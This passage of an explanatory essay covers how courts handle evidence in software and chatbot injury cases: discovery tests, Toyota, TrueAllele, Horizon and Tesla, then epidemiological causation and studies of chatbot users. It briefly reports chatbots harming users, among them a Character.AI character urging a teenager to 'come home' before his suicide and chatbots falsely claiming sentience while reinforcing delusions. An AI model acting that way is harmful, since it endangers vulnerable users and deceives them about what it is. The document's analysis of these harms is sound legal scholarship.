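In an injury case, documents about rejected safeguards may matter most. Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. If an email showed that an engineer had proposed having the chatbot warn people on blood-pressure tablets about ibuprofen, and that a manager had rejected the idea because it made answers too long, the woman would have evidence that the company knew of the risk and had a workable alternative. Safeguards that a company adopts can also provide evidence of what it knew. To build the index for its copying filter, OpenAI had to find out which passages its models were prone to repeat, and the index records them.

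Court-ordered disclosure can penalise careful companies. A company that tests thoroughly creates more documents for plaintiffs to find than one that doesn't test. It may respond by testing less, or by having its lawyers curate the results, as Workday did. Courts can reduce this incentive by also treating a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

### A three-part test for access

Judges have decided these disputes case by case, with little guidance on how to weigh a plaintiff's need against a company's risk. Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test. In the first step, the judge denies the request if the plaintiff could prove the claim without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

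The next step compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

benefit of the request / risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline / risk of the baseline

Benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. Risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the request passes, the company can still offer a substitute in the last step if the substitute is just as useful for proving the claim and its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good.

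Suppose the woman in the ibuprofen case asks for de-identified conversations in which people on blood-pressure tablets asked about ibuprofen. Her request passes the first step because the company's logs can show how often the chatbot gave the same bad answer, which her own transcript can't. Suppose the judge then values the request's benefit at $400,000 and its risk at $20,000, a ratio of 20. The baseline might be permission to query the version of the model that answered her, with a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $30,000, a ratio of 10. Her request passes because its ratio is higher than the baseline's.

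The company will dispute those figures. If it persuades the judge that the risk is $80,000, the ratio falls to 5 and the request fails. The dispute exists because the company controls the information, and the formula adds to that advantage because it depends on what a leak would cost, which the company knows far more about than she does.

The formula also gives odd results when the baseline carries almost no risk, perhaps because the old model is still publicly available. The ratio then becomes enormous, and almost any further request fails. The woman could lose access to internal documents because ordinary queries carry so little risk, even though queries can't show what the staff knew. Cen and colleagues could answer that the baseline for negligence should include evidence of knowledge, but in their own example of a publisher suing over copied articles, the baseline is only the ability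 to query the models.

Measuring the benefit of access by the cost of a replacement can also overstate it. A frontier model is extremely expensive to train, so access to its weights would score as a huge benefit even in a case that hardly needs them. Cen and colleagues expect a demand for full weights to fail their test, but that result seems to require measuring how much the weights would help prove the claim. The formula gives no clear value for access to an internal email, because it can't be replaced at any price.

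The formula also omits user privacy, except to the extent that a leak would hurt the company. Wang and Stein considered users' interests directly, and a judge applying the formula would need to add them.

The rest of the test is more useful. Its baseline guarantees a plaintiff with a valid claim some access, whatever the company says about trade secrets. The requirement that a substitute be equally useful would also have given Wang a simple reason to reject OpenAI's proposal to run its own search of the 20 million conversations. A list of matching passages could have shown that ChatGPT had copied some articles, but the publishers could not have used it to find summaries or to check how often copying occurred.

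## Source code and machine records in software cases

A plaintiff who wins access to a company's files still has to find the fault in them and connect it to the injury. Experts have tried to do this with the software used in cars, DNA laboratories and post offices. A fault in such software is usually a mistake in the source code, the instructions that programmers write. In several of these cases, the experts found a mistake but could not tell whether it had caused the harm.

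### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, 76-year-old Jean Bookout left an Oklahoma freeway in her 2005 Toyota Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout said the car had accelerated by itself, but Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. The company has blamed drivers, floor mats and sticking accelerators for such crashes, according to the NZ Herald.

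*An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes a review of Toyota's engine code that began in January 2012. Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines, led seven engineers, who worked in a guarded room with no internet connection. The Camry's engine computer ran about two dozen small programs called tasks, and the team found that changing a single bit of memory could stop one of them. The task that worried them most controlled the throttle and also ran some of the safety checks, so its failure could leave the throttle open and disable the checks meant to detect this.

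In a test, the experts stopped this task in a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no failsafe activated for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the failsafe worked only after she took her foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

The tests showed that the software could cause a crash like Bookout's, but the experts couldn't show that the task had stopped in her car, because the failure left no permanent record and switching off the engine cleared the memory. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Barr still told the court that a software malfunction had caused the crash and that Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal. The code alone could not support such a definite conclusion. The long skid marks on the road were better evidence, since they supported Bookout's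 account that she had been trying to stop.

NASA had already looked for such a fault at the request of the US road safety regulator. Its engineers also had source code, and in February 2011, after ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. They said this did not prove such a fault was impossible. Barr's team had more time, and he testified that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's main memory had built-in protection against corrupted bits. How much weight to give a review that finds no fault therefore depends on the time and information the reviewers had.

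In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy. *Jury Finds Reckless Disregard in Toyota Unintended Acceleration Death* reports that the company had won three earlier trials, the latest only two weeks before. Bookout's trial was the first in which jurors heard extensive testimony about the source code, according to Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013). The four trials concerned different crashes, so comparing them can't establish that this testimony changed the verdict, but Toyota soon began talks to settle hundreds of other suits.

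The plaintiffs had to show only that a software fault was more likely than not, so the jury could find for them. A federal judge in California took a similar view that month in a case about another 2005 Camry. The driver, Ida Starr St. John, testified that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake and that braking again did not stop it, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013). Her experts did not identify the exact defect behind the crash, but the judge held that a jury could infer a defect from her account and their findings.

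### TrueAllele and other DNA-matching programs

Criminal defendants have often asked for source code and usually failed to get it. Many of these disputes concern TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics that analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sample if the defendant contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead.

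In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, reasoning that the defence could assess the program from patents, published articles and validation studies, which test it on samples with known contributors. The New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite conclusion in a murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The court noted that a sound published method doesn't guarantee that the code carries it out correctly. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all of those studies.

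Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert see the code, but only under video surveillance, with pen and paper for notes and an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Its founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines, but reviewers don't have to work that way. Barr's team had found the faults in Toyota's engine code in less than two years. The court ordered access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order that would let the expert review them properly.

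The court's best example of why code matters was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to disclose its code. An expert then found that FST left some DNA locations out of its calculation, a step its published descriptions had not mentioned. Two computer scientists told the New Jersey court that leaving them out tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

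Omitting a location can greatly change the result because such programs multiply the ratios from each one. Suppose three locations give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.5, for a product of 100. The 0.5 is evidence in the defendant's favour. If the program drops that location, the product doubles to 200, and a reader can't tell from the final number that anything was omitted.

The *Pickett* opinion also cites coding errors in STRmix, another rival program, but that example is less certain. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs supporting Pickett had misdescribed its software. New Jersey prosecutors later denied that source-code review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix.

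*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The courts that refused applied several different legal standards for scientific evidence.

A federal appeals court defended this approach in detail in March 2026. Hunter Anderson was charged with illegally possessing a gun, and TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion linking him to DNA on it. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) wrote that the defence did not need the source code because it could test the program. The defence had the underlying algorithm, a log of code changes and bug fixes, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar results.

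Those five results make it hard to blame Anderson's number on a coding error in TrueAllele, though they wouldn't reveal an assumption that all six programs shared. Bove also noted that one of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's code in an earlier case and had not linked any specific fault to this result. That carries less weight than it might seem to, because the expert had wanted more access than he got and a protective order covered what he had seen. FST's validation studies had not revealed the omitted locations, which is another reason for caution about relying on tests.

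The 21 refusals are a poor guide to a suit against a chatbot company, because they came in criminal cases where defendants wanted code from a company that was not a party, to challenge the evidence against them. Someone who sues the developer can use the broader civil discovery rules, and the software's behaviour is the subject of the case. Even so, the patients in *Lokken* did not get nH Predict's source code.

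### Secret scores for defendants, teachers and disabled people

Knowing a program's inputs and outputs is often not enough to challenge its result. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his scores from COMPAS, a program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The program's owner kept secret how COMPAS weighted the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court held that Loomis had been treated fairly because he could check his own information and dispute the scores.

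A defendant who sees only one set of inputs and one score can't tell which input mattered. Loomis couldn't find out whether someone with the same criminal record but a steadier job would have scored lower. The court also relied on a New York study of COMPAS while acknowledging that nobody had finished one for Wisconsin. It required future reports to warn judges that the scoring method was secret and that no Wisconsin study had been completed. The warnings may make judges more careful, but they give a defendant no way to prove that a score is wrong.

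Houston teachers who challenged their performance scores in court could not verify them, even with an expert's help. Their school district used EVAAS, a program that rated teachers by their students' test results. SAS, which owned the program, would not show the code even to the district. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert examined much more of the program under a protective order than any teacher could, but was unable to reproduce the scores. EVAAS calculated all the scores together and measured them against a statewide average, so checking one teacher's score required the data on all the others. The district acknowledged that correcting one score could change everyone else's.

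This failure helped the teachers. They argued that the district had denied them a fair chance to contest a dismissal, and their expert's inability to verify the scores was good evidence of that. After the judge let this claim proceed in 2017, the district agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. The woman in the ibuprofen case would gain much less if her expert failed to reproduce the chatbot's answer, because the company would cite the failure as a sign that the answer was a rare accident.

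The disabled people who sued Idaho in *K.W. v. Armstrong* could check the calculation because the state's budget tool was a simple formula:

budget = constant + (weight 1 × answer 1) + (weight 2 × answer 2) + …

Anyone with the weights and a person's answers could see how much each answer had raised or lowered the budget. The plaintiffs also found out that Idaho had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias. The state's lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the suit. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records as unreliable before it built the formula.

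In 2016 the court ordered Idaho to redesign the tool and test it regularly. A publisher had objected to disclosure of a copyrighted questionnaire that supplied some of the answers. The court ruled that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's commercial loss, and let people use the relevant parts in their appeals under a protective order.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

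Horizon was the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu ran for Britain's Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Parliament passed a law in May 2024 to quash the convictions.

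Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer's records only if they showed that it had been working properly. The Post Office wanted this rule abolished, according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could see the false shortfalls in their accounts but not the system that had produced them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes rebutting the presumption as oppressively difficult.

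Fujitsu had been recording Horizon's faults all along in a Known Error Log. When more than 500 subpostmasters brought a civil suit, the Post Office first doubted that the log existed, then called it irrelevant, and then said it was in Fujitsu's control. It eventually disclosed thousands of entries. The experts used these and Fujitsu's other fault reports to compile a list of more than two dozen suspected bugs. In December 2019 the judge found a material risk that bugs in the early version of Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Like the skid marks in Bookout's case, the log gave independent support to people the other side blamed.

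People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. According to BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says changing the presumption would not prevent those. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone cited the presumption.

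Late disclosure of the error log probably did more damage than the presumption that Horizon worked, since the log could have rebutted that presumption years earlier. But the presumption also removed a reason to read the log before trial, because prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked.

The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025 in the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to replace the presumption with rules for testing computer evidence, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government preferred to keep the presumption and change court procedure. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

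Probable Futures, an academic research project, suggests scrutinising complex probabilistic systems more closely than regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The distinction is useful because a language model can run exactly as its engineers intended and still give a false answer, whereas an accounting program that reports a shortfall that doesn't exist has malfunctioned.

### Benavides v. Tesla

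In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data. In 2024 an outside specialist, known online as greentheonly, recovered it for them from the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then found the data on its own servers and said it had not deliberately hidden the data.

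The plaintiffs' experts used the data to reconstruct what the car's sensors had detected. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had recognised the obstacle ahead but had neither braked nor given McGee an adequate warning. Without the data, the jury would have relied heavily on the memory of McGee, who had been looking for his phone.

The data weren't enough to establish who was to blame. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs also needed evidence about Tesla's marketing and its decision to let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for.

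In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them, or about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

A chatbot user can rarely recover evidence this way. Benavides's family could hire someone to examine the computer because it was in the car, but ChatGPT and similar products run on the company's servers.

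### Looking for a fault in a neural network

An engineer can point to a line of Toyota's code and explain what goes wrong when the computer runs it. A neural network has code too, but most of it describes how to multiply and add the weights, and it would look the same whether the model's answers were good or bad. The training process sets the weights automatically, so nobody wrote a line telling the chatbot that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. An expert also can't find the mistake in a single weight, as was possible with Idaho's formula, because each answer depends on a vast number of weights together.

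The product around the model contains ordinary software, such as filters, memory and the program that routes each question to a model. Suppose the company had built a filter to add warnings about drug interactions, and a bug stopped it from running. Source code and server records could prove that the filter failed, much as they would in a case about a car's software.

The woman in the ibuprofen case also has an advantage over Bookout. Barr's team found a fault but had no record of it happening in Bookout's car, while the woman has a saved transcript of the chatbot's bad answer. Her expert has to find out why the chatbot gave that answer and whether the company could have prevented it.

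If the expert had the weights, the hidden instructions and the original settings, they could rerun the same version, changing one thing at a time, without understanding what any of the weights meant. Suppose the chatbot calls ibuprofen safe in 30% of runs when the hidden instructions include a line requiring short answers, and in 4% when the expert removes that line. This would be strong evidence that the instruction contributed to the answer, and removing it would be a low-cost alternative design.

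Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it runs and see whether its answer changes. This may identify an internal pattern that contributes to the mistake, but such explanations are usually partial, and another expert may favour a different one.

A version history could show when the problem began. Suppose the expert asks the woman's question on two saved versions and gets the dangerous answer in 2% of runs before an update and 12% after it. If she used the later version, at least ten in every twelve dangerous answers to that question would not have occurred with the earlier one, so she would more likely than not have received a safe answer without the update. The comparison wouldn't show which part of the update was responsible, because a company may change the training data, the human feedback and the hidden instructions at the same time. Change records could narrow this down,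 and they might also show whether anyone tested medical questions before the release.

*Pickett*'s list of test records, design documents, bug reports and change logs is a good model for her request. The nearest equivalent to Horizon's error log would be the company's file of user complaints, bad ratings and failed internal tests. A hundred earlier reports of the same ibuprofen answer would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger, even if nobody there understood the cause.

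An empty complaint file would be weaker evidence that an AI company had no reason to know of a problem than it would have been for the Post Office. Subpostmasters noticed the shortfalls and called the helpline because the money was missing from their own accounts. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer that ibuprofen is safe usually has no reason to complain, and if her kidneys fail two weeks later, she may never connect this with the chatbot.

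## Population and clinical studies in drug and chatbot cases

An engineer can find a dangerous fault in a product without being able to show that it caused a particular injury, as happened with Toyota's software. Drug cases have a similar gap, even when everyone agrees that a patient took the drug and then fell ill, because people who never took it get the same illness. Courts therefore ask separately whether the drug can cause the illness (general causation) and whether it did so in this patient (specific causation). Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide raise both questions, since suicide was common long before chatbots existed.

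### Showing that a product can cause harm

A randomised trial is usually the best evidence of general causation. Researchers assign people by chance to take the drug or a placebo, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and then count the injuries in each. But many trials are too small or too short to reveal a rare side effect, and it would be unethical to run one just to find out how dangerous a suspected poison is.

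Most evidence about rare side effects therefore comes from observational studies. Two of the designs that Green and colleagues describe for judges matter most here. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take the drug and people who don't, then divide the first group's rate of injury by the second's to get the relative risk. In a case-control study, they start with people who already have the injury, find similar people who don't, and compare how many in each group had taken the drug. The result is an odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the injury is rare.

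A 2013 case-control study in the BMJ by Francesco Lapi and colleagues bears directly on the ibuprofen case. It used the records of 487,372 British patients on blood-pressure drugs, 2,215 of whom developed acute kidney injury. Adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen to a single type of blood-pressure drug was not associated with more kidney injuries. Adding one to two types taken together, a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, was associated with a 31% higher rate overall and an 82% higher rate in the first 30 days. So the woman's expert would first need to know exactly which drugs she took.

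In a case report, doctors describe a single patient, with no comparison group. The report of the man who ate sodium bromide is still convincing because his bromide level was more than 200 times the normal maximum and doctors already understood bromide poisoning, whereas no blood test can detect exposure to a chatbot.

Even a clear association may be due to chance, bias or some third factor. Experts often judge whether an association is causal using nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. They consider how strong the association is, whether different studies find it, whether the exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether removing the exposure reduces the harm. They also consider whether the explanation is biologically plausible and fits other knowledge, whether the exposure leads to one specific harm, and whether similar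 exposures have similar effects. Only the order of events is essential. No set number of the others is enough to prove causation, so two competent experts can apply the list to the same studies and disagree.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) compares two California appeals that show the limits of expert testimony. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert concluded from one trial that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The trial's investigators had warned that the result might be a false positive because they had tested many outcomes. (If researchers test a harmless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive.) The expert ignored observational studies that had found no link, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

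In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), the court let experts testify that diesel exhaust had caused a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had reached that specific conclusion. It reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the research is unfinished. People suing in California over chatbots will rely heavily on that argument.

### The "relative risk above two" rule

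Suppose 10 in 100,000 people get a disease without taking a drug and 30 in 100,000 get it while taking the drug. The relative risk (RR) is 3. Ten of those 30 cases would have been expected anyway, so the other 20, or 67%, are due to the drug. In general,

share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a share of 33%, and a relative risk of 2 gives 50%. If a court knows nothing else about a patient, it can treat this share as the probability that the drug caused her illness. The civil standard requires more than 50%, so some courts require a relative risk above 2. If the woman in the ibuprofen case was taking both types of blood-pressure drug, her relative risk was about 1.82 and the share is 45%, so she would lose on that figure alone.

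This rule is best known from the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Between 1957 and 1982, US doctors prescribed it to about 17.5 million women. Families of children born with missing or shortened limbs sued its maker, Merrell Dow. More than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients had found no significant association with birth defects, according to an appeals court opinion reproduced by FlawCheck Citator. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a defence lawyer's history, reports that the overall incidence of major birth defects had not changed either. The families' experts relied on reanalyses of the published studies, animal tests, and the drug's chemical resemblance to other suspected causes.

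Juries disagreed about this evidence. In a 1992 opinion published by Justia, an appeals court reviewed the reported Bendectin cases and found only one in which a finding of causation had ultimately survived. The next year, in *Daubert*, another Bendectin suit, the Supreme Court set out new factors for admitting expert testimony and sent the case back to the appeals court.

Judge Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, ruled against families who claimed that Bendectin had caused their children's limb defects. These defects occur in about one birth per thousand without the drug, so under California law the families had to show a rate above two per thousand among women who took it. None of their experts on population studies claimed that. The ruling was probably right about Bendectin, and in 2013 US regulators approved a drug with the same active ingredients. But the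 studies had found no effect, so the case is a poor test of whether doubled risk is the right threshold for drugs that cause some harm.

Kozinski conceded that the threshold would produce unjust results. Suppose 1,000 people who took a drug get a disease. If the relative risk is 1.9, the drug caused about 474 of the cases and none of the patients can recover damages, but if it is 2.1, the drug caused about 524 and all 1,000 can.

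Epidemiologists make the more basic objection that the formula doesn't always give the probability of causation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls treating its result as that probability a common fallacy, because an exposure can also bring forward an illness that would have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people, A and B, who each have an unexposed twin. A and A's twin both die during the study, but A dies first. B and B's twin survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure shortened A's life.

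For this reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, treats the formula as a lower bound, provided the patient resembles the people studied. On that reading, a court can't tell from a relative risk below two whether causation is more likely than not. Kozinski's claim that such a figure "actually tends to disprove legal causation" seems too strong, and his own footnote allows a plaintiff to combine a lower figure with other evidence about herself.

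### Ruling causes in and out for one patient

That other evidence usually comes from a doctor. The doctor lists the possible causes of the illness, keeps those that general research supports, then uses the patient's history and tests to rule out as many of them as possible. Lawyers call this differential diagnosis or differential etiology.

In the ibuprofen case, other possible causes would include dehydration, infection, a blockage and older kidney disease. A normal blood test from the month before would make older disease less likely, and a scan could rule out a blockage. If her kidneys began to fail a few days after the first pill and recovered once she stopped, the timing would point to ibuprofen. If this pattern is three times as likely when ibuprofen is responsible as when it isn't, the population study's odds of 0.82 to 1 become about 2.5 to 1, a 71% probability that ibuprofen was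 responsible.

Ruling out other causes works badly when most causes are unknown. Only one expert in *Daubert*, Dr Palmer, was willing to say that Bendectin had caused the children's defects. Most birth defects have no known cause, and he couldn't explain how he had excluded the alternatives, so Kozinski rejected his opinion. Suicide is similarly difficult. Researchers know many risk factors but can't predict well who will die, and a doctor who rules out several factors may still have missed the important one.

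Unlike Bendectin cases, chatbot cases have a record of the product's effect on the person up to the end. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) quotes the court's account of Sewell Setzer's last exchange, in which a Character.AI character encouraged him to "come home" moments before his death. The timing is strong evidence that the exchange mattered, but weaker evidence that he would have lived if he had never used the service.

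### Vioxx

The litigation over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, shows that good trial evidence may not be enough to win one patient's case. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The results published in 2000 gave heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group.

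A later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. At a relative risk of 1.92, however, the drug accounts for only 48% of the events among people taking it, so a court applying the doubling rule strictly to this trial would have rejected the evidence that led Merck to withdraw the drug. The confidence interval corresponds to shares from 16% to 68%, so the trial can't show whether the true share is above or below half.

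Robert Ernst, a 59-year-old Texan, died in 2001 after taking Vioxx for about eight months. The pathologist who performed his autopsy attributed the death to an irregular heartbeat and found no blood clot. His widow's lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, argued that a clot had caused the irregular heartbeat and then dissolved or broken up, and the pathologist said this was likely. In August 2005 a jury awarded $253 million, which a state cap on punitive damages would have cut to about $26 million.

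In 2008 a Texas appeals court threw out the verdict for lack of evidence that Vioxx had harmed Ernst. Clinical trials had linked the drug to clots, but the court considered it speculation that Ernst had had one, and evidence about the drug's general risk could not prove that he had. Texas also became one of the strictest states on population studies. In another Vioxx case in 2011, its supreme court required at least two sound studies that each showed a statistically significant doubling of risk in people similar to the patient.

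Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that went to trial, but in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. Claimants had to provide medical proof of a heart attack or a stroke caused by a clot, and show that they had received at least 30 pills and taken the drug within 14 days of the injury. These rules replaced a full investigation of each patient's other risks. Lawyers could design similar rules for chatbots, perhaps based on the number of messages and the days since the last one, but no research yet indicates where to set the limits.

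### Studies of chatbot users

People suing over chatbots don't have a study comparable to APPROVe. The largest randomised trial of emotional effects is probably *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used it more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

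That result is weaker evidence for plaintiffs than it sounds, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The researchers did randomise the voice and the kind of conversation, which had smaller and mixed effects. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, whereas Adam Raine's lawyers say he was spending nearly four hours.

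A different trial, published by Andrew Bean and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2026, did include people without a chatbot. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and had them decide what was wrong and what to do, either with a language model's help or by whatever means they normally used. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. The trial mainly shows that people often fail to get or use good advice. A company could cite it as evidence that a chatbot's answers don't determine what people do, but it doesn't rule out that people follow a short, reassuring answer such as "two weeks of ibuprofen is safe".

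The woman's expert could test that cheaply. Suppose researchers randomly show volunteers one of two answers to a question like hers, and 70% of those who read that the drug is safe say they would take it, against 20% of those who read a warning. The relative risk is 3.5, so about 71% of the people who would take the pills after reading that they are safe would not have done so after reading the warning. A few dozen volunteers would be enough to detect a gap that large, though the company would object that what people say they would do may differ from what they actually do.

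In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare" and cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

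These figures estimate how many users are in crisis but don't show how many are in crisis because of ChatGPT. More than 1% of US adults say in surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year. At the world suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, roughly 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't establish by their number alone that chatbots cause suicide, though the conversations may be strong evidence in a particular case.

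Psychiatric records have the same limitation. In a study published in 2026, a Danish team including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region's psychiatric services. They found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The true number could be much higher, since few doctors were asking about chatbots at the time. But all 38 were already psychiatric patients, and the researchers couldn't tell how they would have fared without a chatbot.

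In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. This helps to explain how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, which is relevant to Bradford Hill's question about plausibility. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm and had no comparison group.

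### How large a study would need to be

Suicide is so rare that most studies are too small to detect even a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 a year. If heavy chatbot use doubled it to 28, researchers would have to follow about 168,000 heavy users and 168,000 other people for a year to detect the increase. The table compares this with a smaller effect and with two more common outcomes, whose rates are only illustrative.

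| Outcome over one year | Rate without and with the exposure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, risk doubled | 14 and 28 per 100,000 | 168,000 |
| Suicide, risk up by half | 14 and 21 per 100,000 | 560,000 |
| Hospital visit for self-harm, risk doubled | 150 and 300 per 100,000 | 15,600 |
| Depression, risk doubled | 5% and 10% | 430 |

The MIT and OpenAI trial followed 981 people for four weeks. At the ordinary US suicide rate, the chance of even one suicide in that group during that time was about 1%, so the absence of deaths in a trial like that is no evidence that chatbots are safe.

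A case-control study would need far fewer people because it starts with people who have already died. Suppose 20% of the population uses chatbots heavily and this doubles the risk of suicide. Heavy users would then make up a third of the people who die by suicide. By the same formula, researchers could detect the difference between 20% and 33% with about 170 people who had died by suicide and 170 similar people who had not. It would be hard to find out how each of them had used chatbots, because families may not know and coroners don't routinely check. Researchers would also have to establish that heavy use began before the crisis, since people often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

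An average can also hide harm. If a chatbot led 100 people to suicide and talked 100 others out of it, the relative risk would be 1, and neither a cohort nor a case-control study would detect the harm, even though the families of the first 100 had been wronged. This may be realistic for a product that refers some users to crisis lines and allegedly encourages others to kill themselves.

### Launches and withdrawals as natural experiments

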